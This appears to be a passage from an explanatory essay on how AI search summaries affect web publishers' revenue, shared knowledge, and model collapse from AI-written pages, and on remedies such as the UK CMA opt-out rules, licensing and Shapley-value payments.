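A short-sighted engine, in Peyronnet's sense, chooses e to make today's answers as good as possible and ignores later effects on the web. Until publishers start leaving, the average quality of the open pages doesn't change, so the engine always gains by keeping more. It therefore goes at least to the point where the best publishers are about to leave.

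In the example it stops exactly there, at 0.60, because beyond that point quality falls faster than e rises. That leaves the web at 35% of capacity, just short of collapse. Peyronnet proves that a short-sighted engine will cross the threshold if renewal fails before the first publisher leaves. That would happen here if π were 0.25 instead of 0.4, because the threshold would drop to about 0.59. Whether the web collapses in this example therefore depends on how much content a publisher produces from its revenue, which nobody has measured.

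An engine run for long-term profit would stop at about 0.48, leave the web at 53% of capacity and, in the long run, earn about a fifth more per year than one run for short-term profit. Google needs pages to summarise, so this long-run gain is the best argument that the loop will stop itself.

Competition weakens that argument. An engine that holds back bears the whole loss, but its rivals share the benefit of a healthier web. Peyronnet proves that as the number of far-sighted engines grows, they will together keep more, approaching the threshold without crossing it. The proof holds only if each further rise in e does at least as much damage as the last. The example above stops meeting that condition just past 0.6, so the next table uses Peyronnet's illustrative numbers, for which the threshold is 0.738. The volumes are calculated with the same formula as before.

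| Equal, far-sighted engines | Share each one keeps | Lasting volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.537 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.615 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.690 | 36% |
| 50 | 0.724 | 14% |

Short-sighted rivals do worse. If four equal engines in the first example each keep 0.6, average quality is 0.5 and each has a payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 per query. If one of them keeps everything, the average share rises to only 0.7 and quality falls to 0.33, but that engine's payoff rises to 1 × 0.33 = 0.33. The others have the same incentive, and once they all keep everything, nobody pays for new pages and the open web halves about every 12 years.

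Real engines have very unequal market shares, and Peyronnet notes that in that case concentration would matter more than the number of engines. A dominant Google would bear most of the damage it caused, so it would have a stronger reason for restraint than any of 50 small rivals.

Measuring user satisfaction wouldn't reveal the danger in time. Peyronnet assumes that, for any given set of pages, users prefer a direct answer to a visit. Satisfaction will therefore rise each time an engine tests a small increase in e, even close to the threshold. But users also lose when the pages disappear. If a direct answer in the first example is worth twice as much to them as a visit, the share that serves them best in the long run is only about 0.26.

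### What the collapse depends on

The threshold exists because the model assumes that the revenue open publishers get from visitors pays for all new pages. Health services, universities and Wikipedia's volunteers also write pages, and most of them don't depend on advertising. Suppose such writers added new material equal to 1% of capacity every year, whatever the engines did. Even at e = 1, the web in the example would settle at about 17% of capacity instead of vanishing. It would still be much poorer, with little news or product testing.

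In the model, AI companies don't pay for first-hand work either. If a search company hired reporters or paid a laboratory to test car seats, it would add content that didn't depend on visits.

The model also leaves out new publishers. It assumes that renewal is proportional to the existing volume, so a shrinking web produces ever less. *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (Krasowski, 2026) instead models entry by assuming that people create a page if they expect enough visitors to cover its cost. In this model, AI takes some of the visitors but also makes pages cheaper to produce. If AI takes 40% of users and cuts costs by 25%, the supply of pages falls to 0.60/0.75, or 80% of its former level. Supply stays at or above its former level only if the percentage cut in costs is at least as large as AI's share of users.

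In Krasowski's model, the weakest sites close first because they have the fewest visitors. This could be consistent with Peyronnet, since weak sites could close while the best ones move behind paywalls. Krasowski also finds that as AI improves, the quality of what people read first falls, then rises once AI is good enough at combining pages. But AI does little to cut the cost of first-hand work, so the supply of pages based on it may still fall.

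The users in Peyronnet's model take whatever answers they get, but real readers might go back to web pages if summaries got worse. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024) shows how that correction could fail. In its model, people leave a forum for a chatbot and stay even after the chatbot's knowledge becomes dated, because the forum now has too few people to give good answers. Everyone can end up worse off than if the chatbot had never existed, much as a new road can lengthen everyone's journey.

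*AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) describes another reason readers might not return. Visits also help search engines learn which sources are good, so when visits fall, ordinary search gets worse and more people turn to AI. In Chan's model, the open web can fail to sustain itself even if AI answers are accurate and users are rational.

### When people stop learning

Many useful pages are written by people who solved a problem of their own. A programmer who fixes a rare bug mainly wants her program to work. Writing up the fix may help thousands of strangers but brings her very little. If AI fixes the bug for her, she loses nothing, but nobody writes up the solution.

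In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model learning as a public good. Good decisions require both general knowledge, which people share, and knowledge of one's own case. A parent whose child has bumped his head needs to know what concussion is, but also how he fell and how he is behaving. Effort spent learning produces both kinds of knowledge, but people make that effort only to help with their own case. When AI advises them on it, they learn less and add less to shared knowledge.

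General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is its precision, meaning how closely people's shared picture matches the world, then the next generation inherits X′, where

1/X′ = 1/(X + gE) + s.

E is everyone's learning effort, g is how much that effort adds to general knowledge, and s is how fast the world changes. For X to stay the same, gE must equal sX²/(1 − sX). When X is small, the effort needed to keep it there is therefore roughly proportional to X².

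Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when learning becomes less rewarding. Suppose general knowledge is already low and falls to a quarter of its level. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a sixteenth. In the model, the reward for learning falls by half, because knowing your own case is less useful when you understand less about the subject. If the elasticity of effort is 4, people reduce their effort to (1/2)⁴, which is also a sixteenth. If the elasticity is above 4, they reduce their effort further and knowledge keeps falling towards zero.

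An elasticity of 4 means that when the reward for learning falls by 10%, people learn about a third less, which is a strong response. Below 4, general knowledge doesn't collapse at any given level of AI accuracy, though it still shrinks as AI improves. Better AI helps people up to a point and then harms them.

Above 4, general knowledge that drops below a critical level keeps declining even if AI gets no better. More accurate AI raises that critical level, and beyond a certain accuracy no starting stock of knowledge is enough to prevent the decline. This is worse than Peyronnet's collapse because a small reduction in AI use may not restore the lost knowledge.

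The model's implications for AI summaries are less bleak than its title suggests, because the harm comes from personal advice. In the model, better ways of pooling general knowledge, which Acemoglu and colleagues say include internet tools, always make people better off and encourage them to learn. An overview that explains concussion in general may therefore help, but one that tells the parent what to do about her own child removes her reason to learn for herself. In one extension, AI both gives personal advice and pools general knowledge. General knowledge still disappears as AI becomes very accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough.

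Kallel and El Louadi's *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on the elasticity, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure. It probably varies a great deal. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they are unlikely to stop learning because a machine answers well. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the model, similarly predicts that in professions with compulsory training, AI will erode knowledge but not eliminate it.

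Kallel and El Louadi also object that the basic model gives AI no way to add to general knowledge, although AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures have already done so. AI could also help the programmer turn her fix into a public write-up in a minute, producing more shared knowledge with less effort. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate the first point. If AI produces some knowledge of its own, general knowledge in the trap falls to a low level instead of zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers that level.

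In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises another simplification in the model. It assumes that everyone in a generation is identical and that generations don't overlap, so there are no older people to teach the young. Robbins argues that including older people would change the results about when knowledge is stable. Experienced people could slow a decline, but they would stop it only if enough younger people learned what they know.

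### When AI takes the easy questions

Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, answers that it probably won't. In his model, which is based on Stack Overflow, a contributor gets some satisfaction from seeing anyone answer a question and a little more from answering it herself, so she is tempted to leave the work to somebody else.

Now AI answers all the easy questions, and only the harder ones reach the site. The contributor knows that fewer people can answer these, so a question may stay unanswered for a long time if she waits. She is therefore less willing to wait, and she takes on harder questions than before. Together, AI and people answer a wider range of questions, and later models have better material to learn from.

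Gans's equations imply that once AI handles the easy questions, people answer harder questions but contribute less often. If AI can answer everything that people would have been willing to answer, human contributions stop altogether. Gans regards this as harmless because AI then answers at least as many questions as people did, but his model leaves out new software and other changes in the world that would make AI's answers out of date.

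Gans also assumes that users can tell whether an AI answer is good enough and will ask a person if it isn't. That is reasonable for code, which a programmer can run, but much less so for medical advice, given how many people accepted the wrong overview in the experiment by Bink's team. Someone who doesn't notice that an answer is wrong won't post the harder question.

He acknowledges that Peyronnet's problem could still arise in one way. Contributors may work for free, but the site has to pay its bills. If it depends on advertising and loses its routine visits to AI, it may close even though its remaining contributors are doing more valuable work than before.

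### What researchers would have to measure

| What to watch | Peyronnet | Acemoglu and colleagues | Gans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that live on search visitors | They shrink, and the best close to crawlers | No direct prediction | They shrink if they can't cover fixed costs |
| Unpaid public contributions | No direct prediction | They shrink | They move to harder questions |
| AI answers in the long run | Worse | Less useful | Better |

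The early evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Stack Overflow's losses fit Acemoglu and colleagues' account better than Peyronnet's, because its contributors never depended on advertising income. For a few months the losses also fitted Gans's account, while people kept asking unusual questions. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, fitted a model to Wikipedia data from before and after ChatGPT's launch and found that AI additions rose as human ones fell. That could mean that AI drove people away, or that the same people now write with its help.

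To test Peyronnet's model, researchers would need publishers' financial accounts as well as their click data. Shi calls for studies that link referrals to revenue and to spending on content. Researchers could then estimate how much less a publisher produces when it loses a tenth of its income. They would also need the ageing rate, which they could estimate by rechecking the same sample of pages every year. On travel pages, for example, they could count how many hotel recommendations had become wrong and how many new ones had appeared. If more value went out of date than publishers replaced, year after year, the web would be shrinking towards a lower level or nothing.

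Companies and countries adopt AI assistants at different times, so Kallel and El Louadi propose testing the learning model by comparing how many public explanations people write before and after each adoption. Researchers should count people who quit separately from those who merely write less, because Kallel and El Louadi expect quitting to drive a collapse. They would also need data from private chats and company wikis, since a programmer who stops posting in public may still be explaining her fixes to colleagues. Even a good study would measure the response over months, and people's habits may change much more over a decade.

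Testing Gans's prediction requires counting the hard questions that people answer, using a measure of difficulty fixed in advance. If researchers defined a hard question as one that current AI gets wrong, the set of hard questions would change with every new model.

Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing sources within one subject, such as health. They could follow pages funded by advertising, pages funded by public health services, and forums where patients answer one another, on topics with many AI summaries and on topics with few. If only the advertising-funded pages declined where summaries were common, the likely cause would be lost income. If the forums declined too, it would probably be because people had lost their reason to take part. The researchers would also have to test AI answers on the same topics every year, because sources could decline for a long time before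 the answers got worse.

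## What happens when summaries draw on pages written by AI?

Even if people write fewer pages, summaries will still have sources to draw on, because AI writes a growing share of the web. An AI-written page can affect later answers through training, when a developer uses it to teach the next model, or through retrieval, when a search system fetches it to answer a question. Researchers have worried longer about training, but retrieval could cause problems sooner because each summary draws on only a handful of pages.

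### Training on copies of copies

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models when each generation learns from text that earlier models wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. The mechanism is easier to see in a system much simpler than a chatbot.

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people and fits a bell curve to them, using the sample's average and its variance, a measure of spread. She throws the measurements away, draws 100 imaginary heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. A sample's own average always sits a little closer to its members than the true average does, so with 100 heights each new curve has, on average, 1% less variance than the last. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. A few runs that keep much more variance raise that average, and a typical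 run ends near 13%, with a curve that shows people as too much alike. The centre of the curve also drifts, usually by most of the original standard deviation, so the final average height is probably wrong.

Larger samples slow this down, since with a million heights each round would lose only a millionth of the variance. But rare items can still disappear. If one page in a million describes a certain disease, and a model writes a million new pages with subjects in the same proportions, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. Once the disease is missing from the pages, it can't come back. After ten rounds, the chance that any page still describes it is about 16%.

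Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that the outcome changes if developers keep the old data and add to it. If the researcher keeps every height, each new batch of 100 is a smaller share of her data. She loses 1% of the variance in the first round, a quarter of 1% in the second and a ninth of 1% in the third, and the total loss never exceeds 1.7%. Adding even a small amount of new human data also helps.

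| What she fits each new curve to | Expected variance after 100 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 100 heights from the last curve | 37% | 0% |
| 99 from the last curve, 1 new person | 68% | 66% |
| 90 from the last curve, 10 new people | 95% | 95% |
| Every earlier height, plus 100 from the last curve | 98% | 98% |

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly concludes that keeping even 1% real data changes the picture for a normal distribution, the bell curve used here.

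Real models degrade more easily than the table suggests. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that keeping old data and adding to it prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors kept building up when only 10% of each round's data was fresh, although that share does almost no harm in the table. So no single percentage of human data is safe for every model. According to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), theorists have paid little attention to the case most like the web, in which new human text and new AI text arrive together.

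Developers can also choose which examples they add to the training data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that generates many candidate examples and selects those aimed at the model's current weaknesses. A strong labeller then supplies verified answers, and the method adds the completed examples to the earlier data.

The web is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top one, because old pages mostly stay up and people still write new ones. Complete collapse in training therefore looks avoidable. But an archive of human text from 2022 can keep a model's prose varied without supplying newer facts, such as how the council voted last week.

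### How much of the web is AI-written?

In 2022 the European police agency Europol predicted that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Every measurement so far has been much lower.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest sample, 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew study, uses the same archive but only pages in English. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers newly published websites. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers newly published articles and comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies appear in AI answers.

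| Who counted | Which pages | When | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | over a third |
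| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | early 2026 | 50% |

The shares are generally higher for new pages, because many existing pages were written before ChatGPT was released. But even for existing English pages, two teams using the same archive and the same detection program found shares of 10% and 33%. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the program's mistakes, including AI text that it missed, while the Pew team reported the share that the program flagged. The teams also sampled pages differently. A threefold gap is still a good reason not to rely on any one figure.

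The trends differ too. The share Graphite measures has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth across the whole web had sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year to 8.1. Both could be right, because Graphite counts only articles. Most of the growth has come from sites with few important links to them, such as those of dog walkers, roofing contractors and pizza restaurants.

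### How often do AI answers cite these pages?

For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI systems. They ran a detector on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could collect, and it marked about 16% as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The true share is probably higher. When the researchers tested the detector on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-run, it classified about 31% of them as human-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%.

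In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) found far more AI text in ChatGPT's references, at 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. They counted pages of mixed authorship as AI-written, while Allaham and Diakopoulos left out doubtful cases. Most of Druck and Smith's questions also asked for the best product, place or person, the kind of question marketers most want to influence. For more general questions, such as how to improve personal branding, the June figure was 27.5%. Someone asking about vaccines is therefore likely to get fewer AI-written sources than someone asking for the best mattress.

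### Do the answers get worse, or only more alike?

Yu, Kim and Kim, of the South Korean search company Naver, tested this in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026). For each of 1,000 questions with known answers, they collected ten web pages, then added up to 20 AI-written pages one at a time. A small, cheap model wrote these pages by combining material from the originals, as a content farm might.

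By the end, AI had written 67% of the available pages but about 80% of the top ten search results. With a ranker that matches keywords, 87% of citations went to AI-written pages. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with the keyword ranker and from 68.4% to 70.2% with a language-model ranker.

The AI-written pages did no harm because more of them gave the correct answer, about 67% compared with 52% of the original pages, presumably because each combined several sources. However, the experiment covered only one generation of copying and questions whose answers didn't change, so it didn't test what happens when AI pages copy other AI pages or when the originals go out of date.

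Dolezal and colleagues found a similar pattern on the real web. AI-written websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites. Factual errors did not clearly rise in months with more AI text, although most Americans in the team's survey believed they had. With only 33 monthly samples, the study could easily have missed a modest rise. The loss of variety is also uncertain, because *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports that AI rewriting can make news more varied in meaning while leaving out where the information came from.

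Druck and Smith simulated what happens when a model's answers become sources for its later answers. They gave a model real web pages and asked it the same question ten times, then had it expand one of its answers into an article. They added the article to the pool of pages, a search tool picked the most relevant passages, and the model answered again. This process ran for up to 30 rounds. All ten answers named exactly the same items for 7% of 742 "best of" questions at the start and for 74% at the end. In a control without the added articles, the answers stayed as varied as before.

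Luck partly determined which items survived. In one simulation about the best video games, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first answers and in none of the last. When Druck and Smith repeated a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch nine times, different names survived each time.

The models cited pages based on their own answers far more often than other pages, including pages that AI wrote for other reasons. The gap remained among pages that a language model rated equally clear and relevant. Druck and Smith suspect that models favour either their own answers or their own style, but they couldn't tell which.

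The simulations set harsher conditions than the real web, because nobody added new human-written pages and in every round someone published an article answering exactly the question the model would face next. Druck and Smith also work for Graphite, which sells advice on this subject. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) points out that the work doesn't show that real AI search is collapsing, and that some convergence is useful, since everyone who asks who won the Super Bowl should get the same answer. The results show why retrieval may be more fragile than training. A summary has room for only a few pages, so a new page can push out an old one that is still on the web, with the same effect on the summary as deleting it.

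### When an error comes back as a source

Suppose a parenting site turns the overview about the child's bumped head into an article and repeats the unsupported advice to keep the child awake. If a later overview cites that article, an audit that compares claims with cited pages will count the advice as supported, even though it is no more accurate than before.

If three other sites copy the article, a parent who checks will find four pages that agree. Suppose she starts out thinking the advice is 50% likely to be sound, and that a page is three times as likely to give it if it is sound as if it isn't. Four independent pages should make her about 99% sure. But the article and its three copies give her no more evidence than one page, which should make her 75% sure at most. She can't tell the difference, because the copies don't mention the overview.

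Parts of this circle already exist. The four systems in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit cited 28 AI-written pages from one site, which was among the sites that supplied the most such citations. The site describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and warns that "Accuracy is hard." How often an error completes the circle is unknown. Druck and Smith could not tell which of ChatGPT's existing references came from its own earlier answers, and their simulations measured variety rather than truth.

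A person can also pass on the error. If a journalist asks a chatbot for the best films of all time and writes up the list in her own words, any detector should classify her page as human-written. Writers copied one another long before AI, often from Google's top results, but copying now takes much less effort.

### Pages made for AI systems to find

Some publishers try to get AI systems to pick up their pages, which marketers call generative engine optimization. Axios describes companies that publish rankings with their own products on top, or pay people to praise them on Reddit. Political propagandists can do the same, as became clear when a chatbot repeated a fake Le Point story.

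Yu and colleagues also tested deliberately misleading pages, in which a model had swapped correct names and numbers for plausible wrong ones. With the keyword ranker, these pages took up to 24% of the top ten places, while the language-model ranker kept nearly all of them out. But even with the keyword ranker, they received at most 0.5% of the citations, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, a drop that may be partly due to chance.

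That is encouraging, but the misleading pages were generic and made with little effort, and a determined company would take more care. A biased ranking may also contain no false statements for a model to detect. Planted pages can probably influence summaries most easily when few other pages contradict them. CJR reports research by Marianne Aubin Le Quéré, who found that overviews about places without local news were shorter and less specific, and relied heavily on databases and aggregators.

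### Filtering by author or by reputation

Search companies could leave AI-written pages out of their summaries. Detectors rarely mistake human writing for AI; in Graphite's tests, they wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of older articles. They more often miss AI text outside the laboratory. Even one miss could matter, because in Druck and Smith's simulations a single recycled page was sometimes enough to start the narrowing. A strict filter would also remove good pages, including AI-written pages like those that were right more often than the originals in the Naver experiment.

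Ranking by reputation is less direct but doesn't depend on a detector. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the web's best-connected sites, compared with 27.5% on the least connected, and on about 6% of pages from American government and university domains. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations but supplied 2.9% of the AI-written pages. Ordinary search already seems to favour human work. In another study, Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles ranking in Google, and that the AI-written ones tended to rank lower. Ranking by reputation would offer less protection if the most reputable publishers blocked AI systems from their pages.

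Neither method identifies where a page's information came from. If a restaurant owner has AI write up her new menu, a detector would flag the page even though its information appears nowhere else. A respected magazine that copies a chatbot's list of the best restaurants adds nothing new, even if a person typed every word. Dolezal and colleagues suggest cryptographic proof that a human wrote a page, but that test would accept the magazine's list and reject the owner's menu.

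## What could keep the sources funded?

Breaking any one link would stop the feedback loop. Moving overviews down the page might let websites keep more of their visitors, and payments could replace the income they lose. An opt-out lets a publisher refuse to supply Google, but that brings in money only if Google then pays for the pages or shows fewer overviews. These remedies would do little for a site like Stack Overflow, whose contributors worked for free and stopped when they could ask a chatbot instead.

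### The British rules on opting out

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for how Google behaves. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (June 3, 2026) explains the first of these rules.

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and its other AI products, both when it trains models and when a model looks up pages to write an answer. Google may not rank a site lower in ordinary results for opting out, or get around the opt-out by obtaining the same pages elsewhere. It must also credit sources clearly and tell publishers how people engage with their pages in AI answers. The rules cover only what Google shows to people in the UK. Most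 of them took effect on December 3, 2026, but Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withdraw individual pages.

Google began testing a switch for opting out of its AI features with some British site owners in June, before the deadline, and released it worldwide at the end of August (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*). According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a site that opts out gets no visits from AI features but keeps its place in the ordinary results. The setting for part of a site can override the setting for the whole, which Google now flags to owners (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*). In June, Search Engine Journal noted that Google had not said whether it intended the switch to satisfy the British rules. Those rules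 would not stop Google from withdrawing the switch outside the UK.

At first, site owners had to decide whether to use the switch without knowing what they would lose. Southern (2026) explained in *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* that the reports Google released with the switch counted how often a site appeared in AI answers. From December 3, Google must also report clicks from AI Overviews by UK users, according to Dobler (2026) in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*.

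Google and the publishers disagreed about how fine-grained a site's controls should be. Google told the CMA that page-by-page control would force it to keep re-crawling sites, which would burden everyone. The CMA saw no evidence of this, and Google later accepted that it could build the control in nine months. Some publishers wanted to leave AI Mode but felt they needed to stay in AI Overviews. The CMA decided that separate switches for the two would make the system too complicated.

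### Why opting out alone doesn't pay

Search Engine Land points out that when a publisher opts out of overviews, Google still shows them, but without that publisher's pages. Agarwal and Sen therefore doubt that an opt-out would bring back many visits.

Suppose ten health sites share the clicks equally on questions about concussion. At the rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the ten sites together get 61 clicks per 100 searches without an overview and 38 with one, including about 3 through the overview's links. The table shows how many clicks one site would get per 100 searches, assuming that Google could not write an overview if all ten left.

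| | Other nine stay in | Other nine opt out |
|---|---|---|
| This site stays in | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| This site opts out | 3.5 | 6.1 |

Whatever the others do, the site gets more clicks by staying in. But if all ten sites reason this way, each gets 3.8 clicks instead of the 6.1 it would get if they all left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The figure of 6.5 clicks for the last site in the overview may be too high, because it assumes that site would collect all 3 of the clicks the ten used to share. If it collected fewer than 2.6, it would do better to leave too. Even so, no site would gain by leaving before the others.

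Real publishers are in a weaker position, because far more than ten sites cover concussion and Google's model may already be able to answer from its training. The British rules let publishers keep their pages out of future training, but they don't make Google remove what a model has already learned. The CMA extended the rules to publishers in every country, partly so that a site that left would not lose visits to rivals that couldn't leave, but it can't prevent a site from losing visits to rivals that choose to stay.

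*Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of AI Overviews and AI Mode and estimated that they had been supplying 21% of its clicks. Clicks on its regular listings may have risen afterwards, but they would have had to rise by about 27% to make up the difference. The estimate is well above the 8% in the experiment, perhaps because it includes AI Mode or because Google's AI features cited this site unusually often. The result from one site may not apply to others, and a change in Google's rankings during the test could have distorted it. Still, the prospect of losing even half as large a share of clicks would deter many small publishers from opting out.

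MediaCat's *Study* reports that many British publishers have opted out anyway. Opting out makes most sense for publishers whose material nobody else has. If only one newspaper covers a town council, Google can't explain last night's vote without that paper's story, unless another site rewrites it. That newspaper can credibly threaten to opt out, and the CMA hopes such threats will help publishers negotiate payment.

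Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that this would not work. The EU's copyright directive gave publishers a right to refuse the use of their work or demand a fee, but Davies and Cohen argued that Google's much greater bargaining power undermined that right. They therefore favour compulsory licensing. In July 2026 the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a House of Lords committee that the authority was ready to work on payment for content if the opt-out did not secure "a fair exchange of value".

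### Who gets paid

About 400 publishers, including the *Washington Post*, CNN, Axios and the *Financial Times*, have joined Google's News AI licensing pilot, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The Information and Digiday have reported that Google is separately testing payments for content in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the terms are unclear.

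Four hundred publishers are a tiny part of the web, and those Abu-Fadel names are all large or well-known news organisations. Agarwal and Sen expect licences to favour such companies because small sites have little bargaining power. A travel blogger is unlikely to get a contract. Licences also don't necessarily pay the people who wrote the material. Reddit's commenters, for example, aren't paid when Reddit licenses their comments.

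Licences also can't replace everything a publisher gains from a visit. A visitor may subscribe or come back the next day, and the publisher learns what she likes to read. Agarwal and Sen warn that publishers that rely on licence fees could become highly dependent on Google.

Sites could instead charge crawlers for each page they fetch, and the charge could be small. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimates imply that a visit earns a site 1 to 3 cents in advertising. If overviews have reduced a site's clicks from Google by 16%, the site has lost about 19 visitors for every 100 Google still sends. Google fetches about 1,400 pages for every 100 visitors it sends, by Cloudflare's mid-2025 count. At 2 cents a visit, a charge of about 27 cents per thousand pages would replace the lost advertising income.

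Google has little reason to pay such a charge, because it collects pages for AI answers with its search crawler, which few sites can risk blocking. Many publishers asked the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers. The CMA judged that separate crawlers would be about as effective as the opt-out controls, but chose the controls as more proportionate. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, argues that separate crawlers would not help much either, because the company that reduces publishers' traffic would still set the terms for using their work.

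A charge per page would also reward sites for having many pages, however little those pages contain. Payment per citation comes closer to paying for use, but a model may rely heavily on one cited page and hardly at all on another. Allaham and Diakopoulos's detector also marked about 16% of cited pages as AI-written, so some of the money would go to sites that had done no original work.

### Paying by contribution

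A fairer scheme would pay each source for what it adds to the answer, which is hard to define when sources overlap. Suppose source A alone would give an answer worth 6, source B alone an answer worth 4, and both together an answer worth 8. If the sources had nothing in common, the combined answer would be worth 10, so they overlap by 2. If each source is paid for what the answer would lose without it, A gets 4, B gets 2, and neither is paid for the overlap.

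The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, solves this problem by averaging. You add the sources one at a time, credit each with the improvement it brings, and average each source's credit over every possible order.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 6 | 2 |
| B first, then A | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

A receives 5 and B receives 3, which add up to the full 8. Peyronnet cites several recent studies that apply the method to the pages a system retrieves for an AI answer.

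Measuring these values for real answers is much harder. The median overview cites eight sources, which can form 256 sets, counting the empty one, and each set needs its own answer and score. With 32 sources, the most that Xu and colleagues found, there are over four billion sets. Researchers can sample some of the orders instead of trying them all. But a language model may write different answers from the same pages, which makes small contributions hard to detect.

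Someone also has to decide what makes one answer worth 8 and another worth 6. If Google went by user satisfaction, a page with an unwelcome medical warning might earn its publisher nothing. Outsiders would struggle to check the scores because they can't rerun Google's system with a page removed.

The model's existing knowledge complicates the measurement further. If the model could give an answer worth 3 without any pages, A's share would fall to 3.5 and B's to 1.5, even if it had learned what it knows from A and B. Agnoli and colleagues found that health overviews with no citations scored about as well as those with citations, so the measured contribution of many pages could be close to zero.

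Copying may be the worst problem. Suppose a third site, C, publishes a rewrite of A's article with exactly the same information. The Shapley value then gives all three sites 2.67. A loses nearly half its payment, while C earns as much as A without doing any reporting. A workable scheme would need to establish who found the information first. It would also need a separate way to set the total, since the Shapley value only divides a given sum.

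### Moving the overview

Changing the results page could return visits to many sites at once, including small ones that will never negotiate a licence. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews lower on the page had no clear effect on clicks, but Google had not placed them there at random, so their position may not be the reason. Researchers could test this by varying the position themselves, perhaps with a browser extension like the one that hid the overviews.

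Google prefers to improve the links. Its announcement to site owners describes more links inside AI answers, previews of the linked pages, and a way for people to choose sources they want to see more often, but it gives no figures for the extra visits. In the experiment, the links supplied about 3 clicks per 100 searches while the overviews removed 23, so doubling the clicks on those links would recover only about an eighth of the loss.

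The British rules require Google to provide a clear way to reach each source, but let it weigh this against the look of the page and the user's experience. A second rule, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within AI features. It appears to govern how Google treats websites relative to one another, not how much space Google gives its own answer.

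### Courts and competition authorities

American courts have so far given publishers little help. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to give publishers a way to keep their work out of Google's AI products. Radsch recounts that Mehta had heard no testimony from any publisher and wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it".

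Radsch argues that Agarwal and Sen have now supplied the evidence, too late for that case but in time for the authorities examining Google's AI search in the EU, the UK, Brazil and India. Their experiment provides part of that evidence by showing that overviews take visits from websites, but they say it does not establish an antitrust violation. A court would also need to define the market and decide whether Google had unlawfully excluded competitors. Abu-Fadel reports that Mehta has since dismissed antitrust claims by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers.

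Copyright law may give publishers another way to seek payment, because courts consider whether a new use replaces the original in the market. Evidence of lost clicks is relevant to that question, but it doesn't show that an overview is too similar to the page it draws on. Copyright also protects a reporter's wording but not the facts she found.

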